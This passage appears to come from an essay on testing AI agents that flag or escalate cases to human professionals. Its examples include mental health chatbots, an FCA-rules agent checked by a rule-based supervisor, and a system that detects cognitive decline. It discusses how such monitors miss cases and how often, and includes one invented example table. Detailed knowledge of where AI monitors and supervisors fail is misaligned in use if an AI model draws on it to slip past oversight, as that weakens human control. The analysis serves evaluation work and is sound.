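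Simulated clients can be convincing. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians rated only 1% of 488 simulated exchanges as clearly artificial. But real people say things that test writers are unlikely to invent. One Ash user set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly.

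Silent running uses real conversations and adds no risk for clients, as long as the existing checks stay in place. The Boston researchers similarly logged AMIE's management plans without showing them to patients or clinicians. Professionals must still read every case or a random sample to measure what the agent misses.

### Experts have to agree on the answer key

All of these tests require someone to decide which cases should reach a professional, and experts often disagree. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, two clinicians rated how concerning the same chatbot replies were, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.41. An LLM judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with a clinician's. The paper cites this as evidence that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. But if the clinicians' ratings are erratic, a judge can agree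 with them better than they agree with each other just by being more consistent, even if it consistently makes the same mistakes.

Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. Stamatis and colleagues' psychologists had to decide only whether a conversation involved suicide or self-harm and whether crisis resources appeared, and they agreed 97% of the time. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbots against a rubric for suicide risk. Their reliability was about 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and adding an LLM judge as another rater barely changed it. Still, in about a fifth of the 232 disagreements, the judge rated a reply as having high potential for harm when a clinician had rated it best practice.

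*SAFE-Teen* (2026) describes a sensible procedure in which three clinicians rated each of 30 conversations without seeing one another's ratings, in rounds of 10 and then 20. They recorded which criteria applied before they saw the automated result. They still struggled to agree on the right balance in safety approaches. A law firm's lawyers would probably have the same trouble agreeing on the line between information and advice. They could label a small batch separately, discuss the differences, rewrite the standard and then label a fresh batch.

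Some disagreement will remain, and a majority vote hides it. In this invented example, three lawyers label 1,000 conversations:

| Who thinks the case needs referral | Cases | Flagged by the agent | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lawyers | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| At least two | 60 | 52 | 87% |
| At least one | 90 | 61 | 68% |

The firm should report all three rows and how often the lawyers agreed. Reporting only the first row would make the agent look excellent, because that row leaves out the doubtful cases.

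### The REGLLM pilots

Even with settled labels, a small test can give the wrong answer. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, built a test system called REGLLM for agents that answer questions about the rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and tried it out on a deliberately small scale. The agent can search the rulebook, cite a provision, give an answer or escalate to a qualified human. REGLLM keeps three kinds of evidence separate, because each can fail for different reasons:

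- Code checks whether the cited provisions exist, whether the answer has the required format, and how much its wording overlaps with the source.
- A label on each task records whether the agent should escalate it. Outside a pilot, experts would have to supply these labels.
- An LLM judge scores the answer against written principles, such as fair treatment of clients. (The pilots used a simpler automatic scorer.)

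A supervisor made of fixed rules then checks the agent as it works. The supervisor blocks any answer that cites no provision and escalates the case. It also escalates a case when a rule about competence or uncertainty applies.

Sarkar first ran 12 tasks with a crude word-matching program in place of an LLM. The supervisor raised escalation recall (sensitivity) from 0 to 0.67, presumably two out of three cases, since about a quarter of the tasks called for escalation. It also cut unsafe actions from four to one, lowering the rate from 0.33 to 0.08. Some drop in unsafe actions was almost guaranteed, because Sarkar defines them as breaches of the guardrails, which the supervisor exists to block.

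He then tested a small LLM twice on the same eight tasks, with the same code, settings and random seed. The model's recall was 1.0 in one run and 0.5 in the other. The only differences between the runs were the rented computer and possibly some software versions. If two of the eight tasks called for escalation, a single task accounts for the whole difference in recall.

Sarkar also trained a version of the model to give better answers. This training appeared to halve recall from 1.0 to 0.5 in the first run and double it from 0.5 to 1.0 in the second. Training aimed at escalation made no measurable difference. If he had stopped after one run, he could have reported a large effect. He therefore treats the variance as his main result, since pilots of this size can't separate a real improvement from noise.

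The supervisor never intervened in either run. The LLM cited a provision every time it answered, so it always passed the citation rule. When it failed to escalate, it rarely reached a final answer that the supervisor could check. The rules' good results against a crude program did not predict how they would work on an LLM.

Sarkar wrote the labels himself, from templates such as requests for a guarantee or questions about provisions that don't exist. No compliance professional checked the labels, and no human reviewer took part in the study. The study therefore measures whether the software escalated when Sarkar thought it should.

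Larger tests vary from run to run too. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), an LLM judge assessed 294 conversations with mental health chatbots, and its verdict changed on 10.2% of them when the researchers ran it again. Verdicts from a layer of fixed rules changed on 12.6%, because the layer still relied on an LLM to extract the facts. A firm should run each test several times and report the spread.

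The test also needs far more cases than Sarkar had. For each version of the agent, a firm needs about 200 cases that require escalation to tell a sensitivity of 80% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence. If only 1% of conversations need escalation, experts would have to read 20,000 conversations to find 200. Most firms will instead put together a test set with extra problem cases.

### Why test cases must resemble practice

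A test set of this kind can make the agent look more accurate than it is. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* describes a system, reported in January 2026, that searches doctors' notes for signs of memory loss or confusion. Five LLM agents refine its instructions by analyzing its mistakes. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* explains that the system first worked on a balanced set, in which half the records showed signs of decline, until it agreed with clinicians about 91% of the time. The researchers then tested it on new records, about a third of which showed signs of decline. Its specificity was 98%, but its sensitivity was 62%, so it missed nearly four in ten cases.

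CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), the research group's own account, attributes the drop in sensitivity to a "prevalence shift". That can't be the whole explanation, because sensitivity is measured only on real cases and doesn't fall when they become rarer unless the cases themselves also change. The new cases may have been subtler. The system had also tuned itself on the balanced set, so its score there was probably too high. It did particularly badly when a concern appeared only in a list of diagnoses with no description.

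Wrong labels also accounted for some of the system's apparent misses. An expert who re-read those cases agreed with the AI in 44% of them. Removing these would raise sensitivity to about 74%, still well short of 91%. Re-reading only the disagreements favours the AI, however, because nobody rechecks the cases where it made the same mistake as the clinicians.

Even the second test had a far higher share of positive cases than many services would. When a third of records are positive, about 94% of the system's flags would be right, which supports CLAI's claim that clinicians can trust them. If only 1% of records were positive, about 24% of the flags would be right. A firm can measure sensitivity on a test set with extra problem cases, provided the cases come from its own clients and the agent has never trained on them. It should then use the real rate of problem cases to predict how many false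 alarms its reviewers will get.

### What to track after launch

The health informatician Julia Adler-Milstein, who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that flags must be accurate, reach the right person and lead to a clear next step. A firm can track each of these, as well as what the agent misses:

| Measure | Part of the chain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in a random sample of unflagged cases | Monitor | The upper bound exceeds the target |
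| Share of flags that are right | Monitor | It falls, and reviewers start to skim |
| Time until a reviewer opens a flag, and flags still unread | Queue | Clients act before anyone has read the case |
| Share of planted errors corrected | Reviewer | It falls as caseloads rise |
| Sound drafts made worse, according to a second expert | Reviewer | Edits do more harm than good |
| Errors that clients discover later | Whole chain | The agent never flagged them |

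Banks have long monitored transactions for money laundering, and their regulators expect regular testing. *Transaction Monitoring Methods*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, calls for tests before and after a system goes live and a review at least once a year. A compliance officer or senior management must approve changes. The guidance also calls for independent checks that software meant to reduce false alarms is not suppressing cases the bank should report. A firm that adjusts its supervisory agent because reviewers complain about false alarms needs the same check.

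A firm should test the arrangement again whenever it adopts a new version of either model or changes the agent's instructions, written standard or threshold. It should also retest after changes outside the software, such as a new law, clients who write in another language, or a heavier caseload for reviewers.

Frequent model updates make the random sample much less informative. Experts who read 60 unflagged conversations a week, which takes about six hours, read roughly 3,000 a year. If none of those should have been flagged, the firm can put an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of unflagged conversations that should have been. But if it replaces the primary model every three months, it never has more than about 780 conversations from the current version, and the best bound it can claim is about 0.4%. To get back to 0.1%, the firm would have to read four times as much each week or update the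 model only once a year.
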